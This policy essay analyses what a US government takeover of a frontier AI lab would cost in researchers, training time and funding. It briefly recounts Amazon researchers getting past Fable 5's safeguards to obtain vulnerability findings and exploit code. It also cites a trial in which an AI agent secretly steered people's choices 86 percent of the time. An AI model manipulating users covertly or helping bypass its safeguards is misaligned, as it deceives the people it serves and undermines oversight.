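*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collects the labs' own figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code the company adds to its codebase. By August 2026 it led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve its work.

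OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, did 3.1 workdays of work at OpenAI for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to hand all of their AI research, including the decisions, over to AI in 2027 or 2028.

People still choose the research priorities and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Anthropic also acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet develop its own successor alone. Pistillo and colleagues had to rely on what each company chose to publish, and running time and lines of code are poor measures of progress.

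*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to testing what a lab loses when a researcher leaves. It set eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A human or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

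Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Final scores, regardless of the compute used, doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance. They found no new inventions in the 540 AI submissions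 they classified, but the human experts didn't invent anything either.

Every participant received a problem to solve, so TasteVal doesn't test how well they choose what to work on. A lab could probably use agents to replace many of the researchers who design experiments within an agreed programme, but it would have much more trouble replacing the people who set the programme.

### How far compute can replace people

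*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures growth in research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that basis, losing a tenth of the researchers would reduce total effort by only about 3 percent, as long as the lab kept its chips fully in use.

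Labs can redirect chips quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing it gave to one type of Astra training fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI says about 85 percent of the freed computing went to other models, though keeping chips in use doesn't guarantee useful research.

For larger losses, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, supply a standard formula from economics:

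$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is research effort, *K* is compute and *L* is labour. The weight *γ* is compute's share, about two-thirds if researchers' pay is one-third. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, and *F* is whichever of *K* and *L* is smaller. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K* to the power of two-thirds times *L* to the power of one-third. When *σ* is above 1, compute replaces people fairly easily. For example, a lab can run a hundred versions of an experiment instead of asking an expert to pick the best three.

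Suppose *K* and *L* both equal 1 before the takeover, and 220 of the 1,000 researchers leave, in line with the acquisitions in Kim's study. Compute stays at 1 and labour falls to 0.78. If *σ* is 1, research effort falls to the cube root of 0.78, or 0.92, a loss of about 8 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Researchers who leave | Effort lost if *σ* = 2.58 | Effort lost if *σ* = 1 | Effort lost if *σ* = 0 |
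|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4% | 4% | 12.5% |
| 220 | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| 505 | 18% | 21% | 50.5% |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from 27 yearly observations of four labs and got two incompatible results. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but –0.10, effectively zero, when they counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which accounts for the growing size of models. The data were rough, because they had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

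The exact value of *σ* matters less than this disagreement suggests. Even if it were only 0.25, losing 220 researchers would reduce the effort by about 10 percent. The loss would approach 22 percent only if compute could hardly replace people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that AI progress would double in speed if researchers worked about five times faster. If the same relationship held in reverse, losing 220 people would again mean a loss of about 10 percent.

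The formula treats all researchers as equally valuable and assumes that those who stay work as hard as before. If they did a tenth less work, the 8 percent loss would grow to 11 percent. The loss would be larger still if the best researchers left first.

Agents could make the losses in the table much smaller. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, then at OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 to 1, losing 22 percent of the people would remove about 3 percent of the labour and 1 percent of the research effort. But if agents needed constant direction and everyone was already directing as many as they could, the agents' useful work would fall in proportion to the staff, and the losses would be as large as the table shows.

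### Would the government lose less by waiting?

jhallard infers from automation that researchers' power to disrupt a takeover may be temporary. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. One in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. It can replace executives, or threaten them with personal liability, far more easily than it can make hundreds of researchers do their best work. A government that waited might therefore gain control of a lab that was still at the frontier. jhallard thinks this may be the likeliest outcome in the long run, but doubts that politicians would be patient enough.

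One weakness in the argument is that each departure may slow the research more as fewer people remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a set of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, the human share shrinks, but the rest of the work still depends on it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, makes a similar point about programming. If work other than coding strictly limits a project, even unlimited coding speed can raise output only so far.

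There are already signs of such a limit. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, according to a company figure quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. If some of those people left, the sessions would wait longer. A lab that had stopped hiring junior researchers would also have fewer people to promote in their place.

People also have to judge the agents' work. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that human researchers agree with the experts' preferences 77 percent of the time, so even specialists disagree fairly often about which research is worth doing. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A team that had lost its most experienced members would presumably be easier to mislead.

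Agents also need compute to run and to carry out experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some ways around a compute shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments. Until AI can do that reliably, though, experienced researchers would take the skill with them when they left. If a takeover both cut the compute supply and drove out those researchers, each loss would make the other worse.

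Interruptions would still set the research back even if fewer people's departures could cause them. If automation doubled the pace of research, a one-month interruption would prevent as much progress as a two-month interruption would have before.

Waiting would at least make it cheaper to pay people to stay. If the essential group shrank to 50 people, the government could offer each of them $50 million for half the cost of the $5 billion in bonuses considered earlier, though many might already be too rich for the money to persuade them.

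## What would happen to training runs already under way?

A takeover would probably happen while a lab was training its next model. Interrupting the training would do little harm, because training software has to stop and restart many times anyway. A pause would delay training by about the length of the pause, plus a few hours or days to restart. The bigger risk is that officials or suppliers would prolong a short pause.

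### How a large run works

A lab splits a training run among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). *FailBench* (2026), a study of crashes in training systems, explains that each GPU works on its own piece and that they all exchange results at every training step. If one GPU drops out, the others usually have to wait for it.

Large training runs are interrupted often. In jobs with more than 32 GPUs, the average time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, according to research that *SPARe* (2026) cites. Around the start of 2022, Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips and restarted more than 105 times, or once every 14 hours (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At 100,000 GPUs, production data in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000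 GPUs* (2026) show a failure every 18 minutes.

Labs cope with interruptions by saving checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which a run can resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a checkpoint holds besides the weights, including the step number, the state of the random-number generators and the running averages that determine how far each weight moves next. With all of these, a resumed run continues almost as if it had never stopped.

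When a chip fails, the software notices within about a minute, finds the faulty machine, and either brings in a spare or carries on with fewer chips. It then loads the last checkpoint. *SPARe* gives a formula for how often to save one:

$$T_c = T_s + \sqrt{T_s^2 + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)}$$

If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds, failures come every 18 minutes and a restart takes 10 minutes, the lab should save a checkpoint about every six minutes. A typical failure would then destroy about three minutes of work.

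At that scale, restarting wastes more time than redoing lost work. A run that spends 10 of every 18 minutes recovering makes progress only 44 percent of the time, whereas at 32,000 GPUs recovery wastes only 3 to 5 percent of GPU time. Engineers are therefore developing ways to keep healthy chips working while the others recover. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that its runs were productive up to 97 percent of the time.

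Most failures can be fixed without human help. In two large ByteDance training jobs, the system resolved 73 and 57 percent of incidents by removing the faulty machine and restarting. Across 19 of the company's jobs, restarting on the same hardware was enough to fix 22.7 percent of failures, according to *Leto* (2026). But engineers still have to be on call, partly because they change the code during a run and those changes can cause failures. In one ByteDance job, a new feature for handling long texts caused several. Engineers also have to notice when the chips are working but the model has stopped improving.

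### Why a change of owner would not ruin a run

If the government bought a lab and left the engineers alone, its training runs would continue. If officials ordered everything to stop, the latest checkpoint of each run would survive, unlike a blast furnace such as British Steel's, which can suffer permanent damage if it goes cold.

A pause delays a training run by the length of the pause, plus the time to redo work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time to restart. If officials stopped a run for ten days, the lab would lose a few minutes of work and perhaps two days testing machines that had sat idle, so the model would be finished about twelve days late. The two days are a guess, since published restart times come from runs that stopped for minutes.

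A clumsy takeover could do more damage, for example if officials cut the power before the system saved a checkpoint or locked out the only people with the passwords. Labs generally keep copies of recent checkpoints in more than one place, though, so losing weeks of training would take unusual carelessness.

A pause might delay the lab less than it delays the run. If officials paused only one model, the lab could use that model's chips for other work, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August. During a very long pause, researchers might also find better methods and prefer to start a new model. That would waste the computing already used on the old one, but the lab wouldn't have lost the whole period.

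### What an idle cluster costs

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives a recent price for a very large cluster. Under the terms published in June 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of both companies' filings. That is about $126 per GPU per day. The companies have since expanded the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December.

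The table shows how much money would go to waste if these chips did nothing.

| Length of pause | 100,000 GPUs | 325,000 GPUs | Anthropic's full SpaceX capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $12.6 million | $41 million | $102 million |
| One week | $89 million | $288 million | $713 million |
| One month | $385 million | $1.25 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Six months | $2.3 billion | $7.5 billion | $18.6 billion |

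The first column assumes that a smaller cluster costs the same per chip. The price is also only a rough guide to training costs. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the original deal included both older and newer chips, and that Anthropic planned to use them mainly to serve customers. A cluster of only the newest chips would cost more.

Pausing a training run would not end a lab's obligation to pay for computing capacity. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

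Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for six months would cost only about 0.2 percent of the price of a lab bought for $1 trillion. The lost time matters far more, because stopping all of a lab's training for that long would use up most of the seven-month US lead that jhallard estimated, unless other American labs kept going.

### Chips that belong to someone else

A lab's access to its rented clusters would depend on how the government took over the lab. If the government bought the lab's shares, the leases would normally continue because the tenant would still be the same company. If it seized the lab's assets and moved them into a new agency, it would also need to transfer the leases, and commercial contracts often forbid transfers without the supplier's consent.

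Some contracts also have a change-of-control clause, which lets one side leave if the other gets a new owner. Reports on Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX don't mention one, but SpaceX would hardly need it to leave, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors reads the filings as allowing SpaceX to first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other. If SpaceX gave notice that early, Anthropic would lose the first group of chips by early April and the rest by the end of May.

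SpaceX might want to cancel its deal to provide Anthropic with chips. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for them or use them for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. If the government took over Anthropic but left xAI alone, SpaceX could help its own lab by taking the chips back. Anthropic would also have trouble replacing them quickly, because much of its future capacity depends on suppliers that have yet to arrange financing, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before that capacity arrives.

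Investment researchers at PitchBook (2026) estimate that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity and software changes. They don't say how long it would take. Copying the files would be quick, but moving a run from Nvidia chips to Google's or Amazon's could easily take weeks, because engineers would have to adapt the code and check that the model still learned in the same way.

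The government would have good ways to keep the chips available. It could offer SpaceX a longer contract or, if Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act, issue a priority order under it. Even if SpaceX gave notice of cancellation on the first day it could, officials would have about three months to respond. A cancelled lease would therefore cause a long stall only if the government planned badly or got into a legal fight with SpaceX.

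### The June 2026 order

A government can also delay training by keeping people away from it. The closest precedent is an order that made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud supplier, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

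Amazon's concerns reached the White House. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to take them seriously. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

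The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. The law firm Steptoe explains that this rule treats giving a foreigner in America access to controlled technology as exporting it to that person's home country. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, says the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department often uses private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but the article calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

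A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but thought a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

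The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's best models, which their American colleagues could still legally use. Nearly a week later, many employees still didn't know why the government had acted, and managers had given them several different explanations, according to a New York Times report summarized by NDTV. One employee asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

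Anthropic sent technical staff to meet Commerce Department officials on June 15. Lutnick first eased the restrictions in a June 26 letter, which allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, two weeks after the order had shut them out. Fable 5 remained restricted.

The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending an order that had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. CyberScoop reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often.

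Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to important new models, assign staff to joint research, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

None of this required Anthropic to stop training. The company evidently continued some training, since it trained the classifier during the suspension. It also launched Claude Sonnet 5 on the day the controls ended, although it may have finished most of that model's training before June 12. Anthropic's two public statements don't mention any effect on its larger runs.

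The order is better evidence of what could happen to the people who maintain a training run. Officials wrote a rule that covered every foreigner at the company, put it into force immediately, and took two weeks to exempt the staff. A similar rule for unfinished models would stop foreign engineers from examining a checkpoint or repairing the code that produced it.

A two-week ban on foreign nationals might still do fairly little harm. If they made up 30 percent of the researchers and could do no other useful work, the lab would lose about four days of its research staff's combined work. Their American colleagues could cover most of the on-call shifts. The loss would be much larger if the ban covered the only engineer who understood a fragile system.

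The June order also ended quickly because both sides wanted the product back on sale. In a takeover, officials might make the ban on foreign staff permanent, and the lab would lose those people.

### Moving to secure facilities

The longest interruption would come if the government halted training until it had protected the weights from foreign spies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security for AI labs. It predicts that the highest, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, would require much more investment over several years.

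Public estimates of the cost are scarce, but the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah gives some idea. Construction began in January 2011, and the site opened about three years later, after electrical faults had delayed it. It cost around $1.5 billion, excluding most of the computers, and had a 65-megawatt power supply, so the cost was about $23 million per megawatt.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 136 megawatts, judging by the SpaceX site that Anthropic rents, which uses roughly 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs. At the Utah price per megawatt, a secure building for it would cost about $3 billion, and probably $4 billion or more after a decade of inflation, excluding the chips. The work might take one to three years, with the one-year figure assuming an emergency programme. xAI got its first 100,000-GPU cluster running in 122 days, but it used an existing factory and didn't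 protect the site against a hostile state.

Technically, the lab could keep training at its old site while such a site was being built, then copy the latest checkpoint across. For a model with two trillion weights, a checkpoint might be about 28 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in under 40 minutes. If the new site had its own chips and engineers had already tested them, the move would interrupt the run for perhaps a few days. If the lab instead had to stop training until the new site was ready, the delay would be longer than the whole American lead.

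A cheaper option is to improve security at the existing site. The government could post guards, disconnect the training cluster from the internet and sharply limit the number of people who can copy the weights. Much of this work could be done while the run continued. If officials insisted on a pause, the work might take about six weeks, and leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for that long would cost about $530 million. These measures would make theft harder but would not reach RAND's highest security level. They would also have to start with staff who had no security clearances, since clearances could take longer than the building work.

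The government could let the lab finish its current runs where they are and start only the next generation at a secure site. No run would have to stop, but one generation of models would be at greater risk of theft. Officials who feared an imminent theft might not accept this plan, or any other that leaves the weights exposed for a while.

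## Who would pay for compute if private investors withdrew?

A lab has to keep paying for its chips during a takeover, whoever owns it. By late 2026 Anthropic had enough money to pay its bills for about two years even if every investor and customer left, so a loss of funding would not stop its training quickly. The danger is greater for a lab with less cash, and for any lab that the government turns into a federal agency, because an agency can't spend money Congress hasn't approved.

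### How Anthropic pays for its chips

On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It amended the statement several times in November. Together, these filings give the most detailed public account of how a frontier lab pays for its compute.

Investors supplied most of the money. Mowshowitz read the first filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The second figure matches the accounts for the end of September. According to Sean, Anthropic then had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion in unused credit.

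In November Anthropic raised a further $81.3 billion by going public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3 percent of the shares on offer, so almost all of the money went to the company. That left it with roughly $210 billion in savings.

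Anthropic has spent so little of its investors' money because customers now cover most of its costs. According to the research firm Sacra, revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue.

Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The company said this was mainly because it had spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lab that lost a long lease during a takeover would have to look for replacement chips in the same expensive market.

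The remaining money comes from suppliers. The chip company Broadcom provides $42 billion of credit for Anthropic's chip rent, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt rather than paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. Google's offer depends partly on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, while Amazon's becomes available in steps as Anthropic's computing capacity grows (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

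Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion in compute commitments was too low. The total was blank in the first filing, $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, and $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A small part of the total is for things other than compute. The table divides the total by period, with averages calculated from the totals.

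| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic might never have to pay some of this. About $213.8 billion relates to deals that a party can end early or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The SpaceX leases, worth up to $120.5 billion, are the best-known deal that either side can end.

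OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round it reported in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of that money was conditional. Amazon promised $50 billion but held back $35 billion until OpenAI met certain requirements. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was about $20 billion a year. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. These figures come from statements to the public and to investors, so they aren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's accounts, but they suggest that OpenAI relied more than Anthropic on future fundraising.

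Google's parent company pays for Google DeepMind out of profits that come mostly from advertising, so DeepMind doesn't sell shares of its own. A government that separated DeepMind from Google would have to replace all of that money at once.

### What a takeover would do to each source

New share sales would probably be the first source of funding to stop after the government announced a takeover, because buyers could hope for compensation at best and would have no part in the lab's later growth. Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised if the government bought its shares and left the company intact.

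Customers could leave almost as fast. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, which would pay for less than two months of the compute bills due over the following year.

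Foreign customers would have the most obvious reason to leave, since many would not want the US government to control a system that handles their private data. American customers might also worry that officials would put military work first when chips were short. Few customers whose software depended on Claude would leave immediately, but rival models are similar enough that many could switch within months.

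Lenders might charge less interest than before if they expected the Treasury to back the lab's debts, but they would charge more or wait if officials left that unclear. Google's offer could shrink when the money was most needed, because falling revenue might cause Anthropic to miss the targets on which the financing depends.

If the government bought Anthropic's shares, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the money. But if officials moved the staff, weights and leases into a new agency, the old company might be left with debts and no income, and suppliers would probably demand payment in advance. Amazon has some protection because it holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and, when they fall due, can deduct the money from what it owes the company.

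Using fewer chips would save the government little, because Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end its contract with a supplier only if that supplier seriously breaches it, although Anthropic can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

### How investors have reacted so far

Share prices offer only indirect evidence of how investors would react, because the government has never announced that it would take control of a frontier lab. The clearest reactions come from 2025, when the government bought minority stakes in other companies. Intel's shares rose about 5.5 percent on August 22, the day the government agreed to take about a tenth of the company. Shares of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, rose about 50 percent on July 10 after the Pentagon bought some of them and guaranteed a minimum price for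 the company's products.

Investors in both companies were reacting to government support. Intel received money it badly needed, and the government took no seat on its board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Even so, Intel warned investors that government ownership might hurt its sales abroad. A lab that investors were eager to fund would gain less from public money and, in a takeover, would lose control of its decisions.

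Investors' reactions to Trump's remarks about owning part of the AI industry are harder to assess, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time and so had no daily share price. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution. In an interview that *TIME* published that autumn, he was asked about stakes in the two companies and answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

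OpenAI offered the government a stake, reportedly of 5 percent, while Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares under a related proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A donation would dilute the other shareholders without giving the lab any money for chips.

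The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 didn't visibly damage Anthropic's finances. Revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter, when the restrictions took effect. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth then slowed to 47 percent, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and problems with Anthropic's own models. The restrictions also lasted only 18 days and left the older models on sale, so they were a much smaller shock than a change of owner would be.

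Investors kept funding the industry. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, raised $75 billion on the stock market the same month Trump named xAI as a possible target for government shareholding. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they opened 34 percent higher at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The buyers knew about the June order and Trump's remarks, but they may have thought a takeover very unlikely.

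They may also have given it little thought. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the prospectus may have left out the risk of the government seizing the company cheaply.

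Politics may already have moved AI shares once. On November 5, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (Rahman, 2026) links the fall to fears of closer scrutiny of AI companies and fewer new data centres, and Trump blamed the election result. Both explanations are commentary, and the gap of only about one percentage point between the indexes suggests that most of the selling was not specific to technology.

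### Why untouched labs could lose funding too

If the government took over Anthropic, investors in OpenAI would ask whether it was next. Suppose they saw a one-in-five chance of a takeover in which they would get $60 for a share otherwise worth $100. The share would then be worth $92 to them, and OpenAI would have to sell about 9 percent more shares to raise $50 billion. That would be expensive for existing owners but wouldn't stop OpenAI from raising the money.

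Uncertainty could do more harm than the lower price. If investors expected Congress to settle the future of the other labs within six months, many would wait for the decision before buying shares. A lab with plenty of cash could wait too, but one that needed money that quarter might have to cut its chip orders.

The labs also depend on one another through their suppliers. If a government project cancelled Anthropic's SpaceX leases once they were running at full capacity, SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab, would lose about $37 billion a year unless it found another tenant. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment also makes up about 19 percent of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Doubts about whether the government would honour such contracts could make banks more cautious about lending for any AI data centre.

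If the government took over one lab, rival labs would gain many of the customers who left and some of the investors looking for another AI company. A firm promise to leave the other labs alone would limit the loss of investor confidence in them, provided investors believed it. If the government took over all the leading labs together, there would be no private frontier labs left for investors to lose confidence in, but public money would have to support all of them.

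### How public money could replace private money

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money unless Congress has passed a law providing it for a purpose, called an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from spending, or promising to spend, more than Congress has appropriated, and those who knowingly break it can go to prison. A president could therefore announce a takeover quickly but could not lawfully promise $70 billion for compute until Congress had appropriated the money.

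Congress can act fast when it is frightened. In 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system two weeks after the Treasury asked, even though the House voted down the first version. But when President Biden asked for about $106 billion in October 2023, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and border security, Congress took six months to pass a smaller package. Funding for a government takeover of the AI labs could follow either pattern, depending on how many members thought the takeover was a mistake. In early December 2026 the government was also running on a stopgap funding act, which generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes.

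Whether the lab could spend its own money on compute would depend largely on the legal form of the takeover. If the lab remained a separate company with the government as its shareholder, it could normally go on spending its savings and revenue. If officials made it part of an agency, federal law would generally require them to hand its revenue to the Treasury. The project might then need Congress's permission to spend that revenue on chips, even if it had millions of paying subscribers.

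An agency would also have trouble taking over the long contracts. When it signs a binding contract, it normally needs budget authority for the amount it commits to, even if the payments come years later. Congress might therefore have to approve hundreds of billions of dollars upfront, or write an exception, before an agency could assume all of Anthropic's leases.

Loan guarantees need much less money up front. Under a 1990 law, Congress has to provide only the expected long-term cost of a federal guarantee, not the full loan amount. If officials guaranteed $70 billion of a lab's debts and expected to lose 10 percent of it, they would need an appropriation of about $7 billion. But agencies can offer only the types of guarantee that the law allows, and existing programmes fit AI compute poorly. In 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island whose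 electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy, but that programme finances energy projects.

Guarantees for AI companies have also been unpopular. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance chips. After an outcry she said OpenAI was not seeking one, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Politicians might feel differently about a lab the government controlled.

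The Defense Production Act is a smaller source of money. The Pentagon used Title III of the act, which provides financial incentives, to invest in MP Materials. If Congress granted the Pentagon's full $30.4 billion request for fiscal 2027 and all of it went to compute, the money would cover about five months of Anthropic's commitments.

The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development, in some years more than half of it for defence. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 equal about a third of that total, and nearly eight times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research. But they equal only about 1 percent of total federal spending. Congress could afford to support one lab, but it could not find the money within the existing science budget.

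### How long a lab's cash would last

Public money would have to cover only the gap between the lab's bills and its revenue. The table estimates how long Anthropic could cover that gap alone if nobody bought new shares or lent it money. The estimates use the commitments above and assume another $10 billion a year for pay and other costs. They also assume that revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year.

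| Revenue that remains | Using the September cash ($132 billion) | Including the November share sale ($210 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 months | Doesn't run out by the end of 2030 |
| Half | 23 months | 33 months |
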